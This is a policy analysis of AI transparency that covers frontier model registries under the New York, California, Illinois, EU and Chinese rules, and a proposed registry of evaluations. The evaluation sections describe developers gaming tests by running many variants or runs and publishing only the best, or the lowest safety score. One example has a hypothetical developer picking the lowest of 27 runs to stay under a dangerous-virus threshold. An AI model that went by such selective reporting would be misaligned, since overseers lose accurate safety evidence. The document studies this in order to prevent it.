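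The same comparison helps in judging complaints about duplicated forms. Of the seven companies that wrote reports for the index in 2025, four also filed with the OECD that year, so doing both is possible. IBM scored 95 on the index but has never filed a Hiroshima report. It may see little point in a second form when it already discloses so much, and a way to reuse its answers might help. Reuse would help less with Meta, which is also absent from the Hiroshima framework, because Meta discloses far less.

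Competition is a more convincing reason for secrecy about training. Companies spend billions on computing power, and a rival could learn something from how they use it. Developers disclose the least about computation for the models that outside researchers believe took the most. IBM discloses that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, but we can infer little from that about what a frontier developer would lose by doing the same. DeepSeek is a better test because it competes with the leading American companies, yet it disclosed the hardware it used and how long the final training run took.

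Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers could immediately publish the total computation behind each model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company wants to be "extremely transparent". Publishing the total would give rivals some idea of a company's spending but would reveal much less than publishing the model's data and methods.

Security justifies withholding some details, such as how to get past a company's defences, but not staying silent about those defences altogether. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the index's point for that question, though both cite security as a reason for not answering some of its other questions. Security also has little to do with whether a company reveals the carbon emissions from training.

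Fear of lawsuits fits the pattern of disclosure well. Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, and copyright holders have sued several developers over it. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Publishing known risks could also help an injured customer prove that a company had been warned. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help them in court. But legal risk doesn't explain why so many of them also withhold a model's size, so competition probably explains part of the secrecy.

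Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much priority each company gives it, rather than on incentives across the industry. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers supports this. However, the index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between about 30 and 46. Their shared incentives seem strong enough to keep them off the bottom of the ranking but too weak to make them aim for the top.

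### Too early to tell

The record so far is a mixture of more documents and fewer details about how companies train their models. Both trends can continue together.

It is too early to say whether the Hiroshima framework is growing or has only attracted a burst of newcomers. If 64% of filers return each year, the OECD will lose about 13 of its current 35 and need about 13 new ones to keep the total steady. The evidence for that rate is weak because it comes from a single round, during which the OECD was changing the form. A better test will come in 2027, when the 19 newcomers' next reports are due and France no longer holds the G7 presidency.

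The law may make companies less secretive about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use, and penalties for breaking the rules began to apply in August 2026, after the latest index. If scores on data improve in the next edition, companies will probably be responding to the law, so the improvement would be weak evidence that voluntary disclosure had recovered.

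## A registry of frontier models

Meta and xAI have never filed a Hiroshima report, and no rule penalises them for it. The two main proposals for a registry of frontier models would make it unlawful for customers to use a model that its developer should have registered but hadn't, so developers would have much more to lose by not registering.

### Two proposals

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers of any model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4 would tell a secure government office the model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data itself. The office would keep the details confidential and could deregister a developer that lied.

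Deploying or using an unregistered model would also become illegal. Only a few developers would have to register, but every customer would have a reason to ask them for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues also expected the registry to help distinguish honest developers from the rest, since a company that avoids such a light duty may deserve a closer look. That works only if the government has another way to find out which companies have failed to register.

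McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design in 2024. Hadfield is an author of both proposals, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the later one, so the agreement between them isn't independent support. Under the 2024 design, a developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if it met any of these tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train;
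- its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, at any one time;
- it took at least 10²³ operations and either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had made it easier for people to enter one.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to exclude every model released before January 2024, so that companies wouldn't have to document old products. An entry would identify the developer and describe the model's size, computation, data, general design and hardware. It would also cover what the model is for, how openly it is available, and how the developer protects it and monitors it after release. The developer would have to share the results of any evaluations it had run but wouldn't have to run any particular ones.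 It would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would put constant pressure on developers, and that yearly ones would leave entries out of date in such a fast-moving industry.

The proposal relies mainly on business customers for enforcement. Before using a model above the thresholds, they would have to check that it was registered, much as American employers must check that new staff are allowed to work. A public search page and a digital certificate would make this quick. Developers that didn't register would face fines based on their turnover, but McKernon and colleagues expected lost sales to matter more, partly because regulators can afford only a limited number of inspectors.

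Medical journal editors had their own reasons to want trials registered, but a business that is happy with a cheap chatbot gains little from checking whether it is registered. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose fining customers too, which would require someone to monitor whether customers check the registry.

### What New York will register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the closest American equivalent. From 1 January 2027, its registration section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The amended Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as one that took more than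 10²⁶ operations to train, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York will register AI developers rather than their models. In its statement, each developer gives its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The law doesn't require the developer to name any models, although the office that runs the registry can ask for more information.

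Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or any of the reported facts changes materially. Two years is reasonable for facts of this kind, though it would be far too long for a list of model versions. If a company's address changes once a decade on average, a check every two years keeps about 91% of addresses right.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

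Tying the report to the release is a good way to keep records current. But the Act leaves developers to decide when a modification is substantial and to explain how they decide in their published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one of them report it. Readers also have to collect the reports from each company's website, since the state's public list will name the developers that have filed but doesn't have to link to their reports.

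Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. They don't have to announce a review that changed nothing, so readers may be unable to tell whether anyone has reviewed an unchanged framework since it was published. Some entries in the Dutch algorithm register have the same problem.

Because the filers pay for the office, its funding looks more secure than a yearly budget. The filers also have a reason to complain when a competitor doesn't register. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and twelve companies should pay equal shares of $500,000. If two of them don't register, the other ten must pay $600,000 each.

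The office is very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September 2026. The office opened the registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

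A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of the fee it should have paid. Over a year, the penalty is $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to publish or send a required document, and up to $3 million for later failures. These penalties might also apply to a missing statement. A well-known company would probably worry more about openly breaking the law than about the money.

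### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike New York, California has no separate registration of developers, so anyone who wants a list of the companies SB 53 covers has to compile one.

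Illinois has both registration and an outside check. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. These developers will also pay proportional fees towards running the scheme, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5.

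The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year start later, on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that first qualifies after that date gets 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), also mentions requirements for publishing the audit results. A yearly audit should make it harder for a developer to leave its framework untouched. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the framework rules, so it may not reveal a model missing from the published reports.

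Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The states could still save companies some work by letting them file one statement of basic facts for both New York and Illinois. The tick-box on the Arms Trade Treaty form does something similar for governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

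### Europe, China and Washington

The EU's AI Act comes closer to listing individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum penalty is far larger than New York's daily charge.

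Unlike a registry of frontier models, the EU's database of high-risk AI systems lists systems used for sensitive purposes, such as education and law enforcement. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. One general-purpose model could power hundreds of the listed systems without having its own entry.

China announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to generative AI. McKernon and colleagues report that developers must file within 10 days of publishing an algorithm that generates new content or could influence public opinion. Each filing includes the developer's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The 2021 rules also required filers to report changes within 10 days and display their filing number on their website or app. Both requirements help prevent decay, because each change triggers a new deadline and anyone can notice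 a missing number. But McKernon and colleagues say the government designed the registry mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion, so a complete entry may reveal little about a model's design or its more dangerous abilities.

American federal rules have been less stable. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on the same day he revoked the order behind the police misconduct database. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework. It may cover every important model, since only a few companies make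 them, but outsiders can't check this or whether the government's information is up to date.

### What an entry should contain

A well-designed entry would separate facts by how often they change. The table shows one way to do this, with three linked records.

| Record | Main contents | When the developer updates it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, owners, contacts | After a change, and every year | Everything except personal contact details |
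| Model | Training computation, data, general design, security | After further training or a change in security, and every six months | Broad descriptions and ranges |
| Version | Name, release date, intended uses, availability, link to the risk assessment, status | Before release, after a change in availability, and every six months | Everything |

Each version would have its own number, linked to the model it came from and the company responsible. The registry should define what counts as a new version, because a developer that chooses its own definition can avoid filing. A simple rule would require a short entry whenever users get a different trained model, even if the product keeps its name. The developer would also file one when a change to safeguards or tools makes the published risk assessment out of date. Such changes are harder to define, but if a short entry takes an hour or two,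 filing one unnecessarily does little harm.

Full entries would take longer, so McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar versions into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, say, 20% in size, computation or training data, or did much better on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. To discourage companies from putting all their models in one family, every member would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

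The 20% rule has a loophole if the registry compares each release only with the previous one. Four releases, each 19% larger than the one before, would double a model's size without triggering a full entry (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). The registry can close this loophole by comparing each release with the last version that had a full entry.

Deciding which models need an entry is harder, because computation thresholds become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁶ in 2026 and half that in 2027, which is below New York's threshold. Falling computing costs also bring more unremarkable models above the threshold.

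McKernon and colleagues accept that the thresholds will need continual revision and would prefer to use tests of dangerous abilities once good ones exist. From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act, but legislators would still have to adopt them. It would be quicker to let the operator add a model by name if it performs about as well as those already on the list. The European Commission has a similar power to designate models below its threshold.

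New York's revenue test creates a different gap. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in sales must publish a basic transparency report but doesn't have to register. This spares small companies some paperwork, but a model can be dangerous before it makes much money. Submitting a contact address and a short version record would be a modest burden for any company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

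### What to publish and who should check it

McKernon and colleagues would initially keep everything confidential except whether a model is registered. They worry that public details could help competitors copy a design or criminals find weaknesses, and that rivals might cut corners on safety to catch up. They also think a private registry would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance.

Those are good reasons to withhold the location of computing hardware, detailed designs and flaws that the developer hasn't fixed. But a mostly secret registry would also hide blank and outdated entries from everyone except its operator, and if a government closed it, outsiders would have no copy to rebuild it from. New York already requires developers to publish intended uses and summaries of their risk assessments, so collecting these in one place would reveal nothing new. Publishing training computation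 as a range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, would let readers see which thresholds the model has crossed while revealing little to rivals.

RAISE has a useful rule for anything in between. A developer can remove trade secrets or security details from a published document, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely. It must also keep the full text for five years. If a registry did the same, readers could tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten field, and an inspector could later ask to see what was removed.

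Software could reject blank fields and compare the registry every week with developers' websites and cloud companies' catalogues. The comparison would reveal many unregistered releases and give a rough count of the models that should be registered. Staff would still have to read a sample of entries. McKernon and colleagues want government employees to do most of this work to build up the government's expertise. They cite Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft, as a warning about delegation.

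Government staff are less likely to have the time or access to inspect a developer's internal records. Independent auditors could do that, as Illinois plans. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea. Licensing would give auditors a reason to resist a developer's pressure for a favourable report, because if they gave in they could lose their licence and all their clients. Licensing would help only if the government sometimes repeated an audit itself.

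Developers should confirm each version twice a year, even if nothing has changed. If they don't, the public page should mark the entry as lapsed and show the date it was last confirmed. A version that the developer no longer offers should be marked as retired but stay visible, since customers may still be using products built on it. A lapse could block new sales after 30 days' notice, but existing customers would keep their access, because it would be reckless to cut off a hospital's software overnight over a missed confirmation.

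### A year of new versions

Suppose a developer called Tarn releases a new version of its model on the first day of every other month, starting in January. The table shows how much of the year its registry entry would describe the current version under different filing rules. Every filing schedule starts on 1 January.

| When Tarn files | Filings per year | Share of the year with the current version |
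|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 17% |
| Every six months | 2 | 33% |
| Every three months | 4 | 50% |
| Ten days after each release | 6 | 84% |
| Before each release | 6 | 100% |

The yearly entry is right in January and February and wrong for the next ten months. It is right for two full months only because Tarn files on the day of a release. If Tarn filed on a random date, the entry would be right for about one month. Five of the six versions would never appear in the registry unless the yearly form included a list of every version released since the last filing.

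This matters most when something goes wrong. If a customer discovered in October that the September version gave dangerous medical advice, the yearly registry would still describe the January version. An official couldn't use it to find out which risk assessment applied or whether Tarn had changed the model's safeguards.

Filing at each release could take Tarn less than six times as much work as filing once a year. Suppose a full entry takes 20 hours and a short one takes 2. If only the January and May versions need full entries and the other four need short ones, Tarn would spend 48 hours a year on filing, compared with 20 for a single yearly entry. It would already have most of the facts, because it has to prepare a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model.

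The last row assumes that Tarn never forgets to file. If it missed the May filing, the entry would be wrong until July, and the May version might never appear. The registry should therefore ask for a complete list of current versions at each twice-yearly confirmation, so that somebody at Tarn notices any missing version.

### Who could act as the gate

New York's rule prohibits developers from operating without a current statement, but it doesn't require customers to check that a developer has one. Several other organisations could refuse to deal in unregistered models.

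| Gate | Who would check | What an unregistered developer would lose | How it could evade the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | The official awarding the contract | Sales to public bodies | Selling through a contractor whose product hides the model |
| Cloud providers | Software that manages the provider's catalogue | Business customers who rent models through the cloud | Using its own servers or a provider abroad |
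| App stores | Staff who review apps | Easy access to phone users | Offering the service on a website, or changing the model after review |
| Insurers | The underwriter pricing a policy | Cover for the developer or its customers, or a lower premium | Going without insurance |

Government purchasing is the easiest place to start to require registration. Officials already collect documents from suppliers, and a government can usually set conditions for its own purchases without banning anything. Suppose Tarn earns $2 billion a year, 5% of it from public bodies. Losing those sales would cost it $100 million a year, more than 250 times New York's yearly penalty for not filing. To prevent evasion through contractors, contracts would have to require every supplier to list the registration numbers of the models in its product. This requirement would not affect a developer that sells only to consumers.

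Cloud providers could reach more customers, and they could automate their checks by listing a model only if its registry number matched a current entry. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models as well as other companies', so they would sometimes be checking themselves and would have a commercial reason to be strict with rivals. The registry's operator should therefore decide whether an entry is current, and the cloud provider should only look up the answer.

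App stores would be less effective at enforcing registration because many apps send users' questions to a model on a remote server. A reviewer can't easily tell which model an app uses, and the company can switch models after the review. A store could require a registration number and remove apps that lie about it, but it would depend on tip-offs to catch them.

Insurers have the best private reason to use a registry, since they would like to know which model a customer relies on and what tests it has passed. They might ask for a registration number even if no law required one. But a large developer can cover many losses itself, and the most reckless customers may be the least likely to buy insurance.

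Combining several gates would leave fewer ways around them, as with the medical journals' joint rule. Gates in government purchasing and large cloud catalogues would probably achieve most of the effect for business software. McKernon and colleagues also expect their gate to work best between businesses, and think prosecuting every individual who uses an unregistered chatbot would be a poor use of public money.

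### Models that anyone can download

The gates are weaker for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. After release, copies can spread to thousands of computers, and neither the developer nor a cloud provider can withdraw them. McKernon and colleagues consider this a reason to check such models more carefully before release.

A registry could still record who made the original and when. The websites where developers publish their models could ask for a registration number, and the registry entry could include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files. Anyone could then check whether a copy matched the registered version. But changing even one number in the model would normally produce a different fingerprint, so the fingerprint would identify exact copies but wouldn't show where altered ones came from.

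Responsibility for modified copies is also unclear. RAISE counts the original training when deciding whether a modified model passes 10²⁶ operations, but it defines a frontier developer by the computation that person used or intends to use. A company that modifies someone else's downloaded model with little computation therefore probably has no duty to publish a report on it. Registering every modified model would make the important entries hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. A reasonable compromise would be to require an entry from anyone who sells a modified frontier model to other businesses, or who removes a frontier model's safeguards and then publishes it. People who publish such models anonymously would ignore the rule, and checks at reputable companies would not stop them.

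A developer abroad might also publish a powerful model without registering it. Government buyers and large cloud providers could refuse to use the model, but that would have little effect on a developer that gives it away. The registry's staff could at least create an entry themselves and mark it as unconfirmed, so that users could see what was missing.

### When registration becomes licensing

A registration requirement strong enough to make developers file can also keep a model off the market. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, if the government removed a developer from the registry for giving deceptive answers, nobody could lawfully use its models. Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as a foundation for licensing in areas that need it, such as models that help run the power grid. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation,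 but they list licensing, limits on access and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could make possible.

People who want stricter regulation may see this as an advantage, but it also gives developers a reason to resist registration or reveal as little as possible. The prospect of a future restriction adds to exposure in the filing inequality. Spangler reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has already said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

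Registration differs from licensing in practice only if officials cannot refuse an entry. A registration law could require the registry's operator to accept any complete entry within five working days, and treat the model as registered if the operator misses that deadline. An official who disliked the model's risk assessment would then need some other law to stop the model's release. Removing an entry for false answers should require a hearing and allow an appeal. New York requires a hearing before its office imposes a penalty, but the office decides what information a statement must contain, so it could require more over time.

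These limits wouldn't stop a government from restricting a model in other ways. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the federal arrangements as licensing in practice, although Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement and the government had no public model registry.

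## A registry of evaluations

A model's registry entry would link to the developer's risk assessment, which usually relies on evaluations that the developer chose. Readers can see the published results but can't tell how many other tests the developer ran. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the developers reported these tests and whether they ran others.

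Selective publication is an old problem in medicine, even though a drug company can't quietly run the same trial many times. AI tests are much easier to repeat, and a developer can often rerun one overnight. An evaluation registry would list tests before anyone runs them, so that people could see when a result is missing, as they can when a registered clinical trial goes unreported.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

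Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model, and a high score brings a developer valuable publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under private names. It found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Developers didn't have to publish every variant's score, so they could test many and release the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating because one of their models seemed to appear too rarely.

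Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to test how much luck affects a score, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, that LMArena had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also objects to a simulation of the advantage from private testing, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed variants would differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after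 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

### How much luck adds

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. If a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average. The table shows by how much, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

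| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The identical Cohere models had margins of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 (11 ÷ 2.25), which is plausible for models with more votes. Much of the disagreement about luck therefore depends on how many votes each variant receives.

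Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from testing many of them is genuine. LMArena says helping developers find their best model is good, which is fair if they then release that model. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matches the one customers can use.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck on its score fades. Most tests lack this correction, and a score published in a system card stays fixed. In safety testing, the developer may prefer a low score. Suppose a model has an even chance of correctly answering each of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, and its developer has promised extra safeguards if it scores above 45%. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the lowest of 27 runs would average about 40%. If the developer reported only that run, readers who didn't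 know about the other 26 could wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

### Shared formats and their upkeep

So far, researchers have done more to standardise published results than to register tests in advance. The largest effort is Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database that the EvalEval Coalition, an international group of researchers, launched in February 2026. Each record can include who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, their settings and what the score means. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows why these details matter. Published scores for one LLaMA model on the same test, MMLU, included both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers had used different software.

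The database had more than 200,000 results by early May 2026 and later grew to about 229,000, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Contributors can't delete a record or secretly overwrite it. But many records lack details. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the platform used to run the model was identified only 2% of the time. Much of the data comes from leaderboards, papers and software logs, so the database can't include results that nobody shared, just as incident databases built from press reports can't include incidents that the press didn't cover.

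The coalition also runs Evaluation Cards, a website that displays these records, including their blank fields. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Of the 181 groups of results they could compare across organisations, 94 (52%) contained results that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

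The fields for a link to an advance registration and for maintenance status were empty for all 635 tests. The software fills most fields from published documents, so it may have missed a few registrations, but *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require them. Evaluation Cards was still online in November 2026. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* encourages developers to disclose how many attempts they made.

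Contributors can copy results from the database to model pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. Badges there show whether a score came from the model's author, someone else or an independent check. However, authors can hide results on their own models' pages, and the copying tool handled only four tests. Leading models had already scored more than 94% on GSM8K, one of the four, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026).

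STREAM is a standard for what developers write in their own reports about tests of chemical and biological dangers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria, including the exact model version, the number of runs, and whether the developer registered in advance what result would have changed its conclusion. There is little evidence of adoption. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard, but all three were published before it.

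PREP-Eval comes closest to a design for advance registration. It divides an evaluation into six phases. The evaluator files a plan after the third, publicly or privately, and adds a final report after the sixth that explains any departures from it. PREP-Eval is still a protocol rather than a working registry, although *PREP-Eval v1.0* says the team plans a repository of examples. Carro and colleagues also note that Britain's AI Security Institute already registers some of its own evaluations in advance and says this speeds up the work.

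### Why registration has to come first

Registering tests before they run shows how many were planned, which published results alone do not. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer that releases a new version every two months, registers 40 tests of its May version. By the due date it has published 31 results, explained why 6 are missing and said nothing about the other 3. Readers can see that 78% of the planned results are public and ask about the 3 that are overdue. If Tarn had registered tests only after running them, the registry might show 31 complete entries and no sign of the other 9.

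The table shows what an entry could contain before the test begins.

| Field | Example | What a reader could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tarn's May version, with its number in the model registry | Whether Tarn tested the version it sells |
| Test and its version | Virology questions, version 2, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Whether anyone changed the questions |
| Settings | Safeguards off, web search on, one hour per question | Whether another result is comparable |
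| Number of attempts | Five runs, with Tarn reporting the average | Whether Tarn picked the best run |
| Who runs it and who pays | An outside laboratory, paid by Tarn | Who had an interest in the result |
| Decision rule | Above 45%, Tarn adds safeguards before release | Whether Tarn moved the line afterwards |
| Due date | Release day, or 90 days after the test starts if that is sooner | Whether the result is late |

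By the due date, Tarn would add the result or a specific reason for its absence, such as a fault in the test. If it did neither, the entry would automatically change to "overdue". A cancelled test should stay on the list, because otherwise Tarn could delete its failures.

The registry should let evaluators change their plans as long as it keeps the original versions. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its plan. Few people would read that many, so the final report should list those that could have affected the result.

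A dishonest developer could run a test in secret and register it only after seeing a good result. This is harder to prevent than in medicine, where hospitals and patients know that a trial is under way. Outside researchers can solve the problem by registering a test before the model is available. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a plan filed on 25 March 2026 and then applied to six models released later, so the researchers couldn't have tried the test on those models first. A developer has early access to its own models, so someone else would have to run the test or inspect the developer's computing logs.

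### Who could require registration

In September 2005, medical journals got thousands of trials registered by threatening not to publish the results of unregistered ones. Four kinds of organisation could put similar pressure on AI developers.

| Gate | Cost of checking | Loss to a developer that doesn't register |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | Low, since the operator already knows how many variants it tested | High for publicity, but almost nothing for safety tests |
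| Conferences | Low to confirm an entry, high to review confidential evidence | High for academics, low for a company that publishes on its own website |
| Government institutes | Medium, since staff have to understand the test | Medium where testing is voluntary, high if a sale or release depends on it |
| Auditors | High, since they have to search internal logs | High where the law requires an audit, otherwise low |

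Leaderboards are the easiest place to start. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. A developer that tested exactly 10 would avoid the mark, even though the best score among 10 equally good variants is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors too high. LMArena could easily show the number of variants beside every score without naming unreleased products. As with the medical journals, the rule would work best if rival leaderboards adopted it too.

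*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that conference papers list each safety claim and the evidence someone would need to check it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, could also ask for a registration number. This would improve academic papers but have little effect on system cards, which companies can publish without going through a conference.

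Government institutes could refuse to test a model until its developer had registered its own safety tests. The institutes have begun to agree on methods. For example, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside evaluators. But where developers give access voluntarily, an institute that refused would lose its chance to examine the model.

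Auditors are best placed to find unregistered runs because they could compare the registry with a developer's logs. The yearly audits that Illinois plans will cover compliance with the state's framework rules, so they would help most if a developer committed in its framework to registering its tests.

### Four practical difficulties

A full description of a test can end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then score well without being more capable. Training on similar questions can also raise scores. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A public entry therefore shouldn't include the questions. The test's name and a fingerprint of the test file are enough to show later that nobody changed the file. Detailed logs can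 also have some protection. Epoch AI, for instance, makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can read its logs, to keep out programs that collect training data.

Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps at which a model helps someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also let confidential reviewers examine such evidence. If the reviewers couldn't see the evidence, the authors could mention the result but not use it to argue that the model was safe enough. In a registry, the public entry could be marked "restricted" and name whoever held the result, so readers would still know that the test took place.

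Tests also go out of use quickly. Hugging Face now lists its Open LLM Leaderboard as archived, after evaluating more than 11,000 models since 2023. Age matters less for a test score than for a company's address, because a score from March remains a correct record of that month's result. The operator mainly needs to mark old tests as retired. Deadlines for reporting results must be short, because the one-year limit used for clinical trials would be useless if developers replaced both the model and the test within nine months.

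The number of informal runs is harder to deal with. If Tarn saves 200 versions of a model during training and runs 50 automatic tests on each, it makes 10,000 runs before release. Software could register them all, but readers would struggle to find the few that mattered. PREP-Eval suggests that developers decide in advance which tests they will use to follow progress and which to use on the final model.

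### Which tests should count

A sensible rule would require developers to register only the tests they cite in a safety decision, such as releasing a model or deciding that it needs no extra safeguards. Most of the company safety policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already compare test results with thresholds for dangerous abilities. If Tarn used 20 such tests on each of the six versions it releases a year, it would file 120 entries. At half an hour each, they would take 60 hours, which is manageable for a company with $2 billion in sales. Engineers could still explore freely without registering their tests. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that fixing some choices in advance can be needlessly restrictive, and that registration doesn't guarantee that a test measures the right thing.

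The main argument against the limit is that developers choose what to cite after seeing the results. Tarn could run ten tests for help with biological weapons, cite the three most reassuring and say that the other seven played no part in its decision. The registry would then have the same gap as a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues avoid a similar loophole by applying their rule to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, regardless of what the authors conclude from the test.

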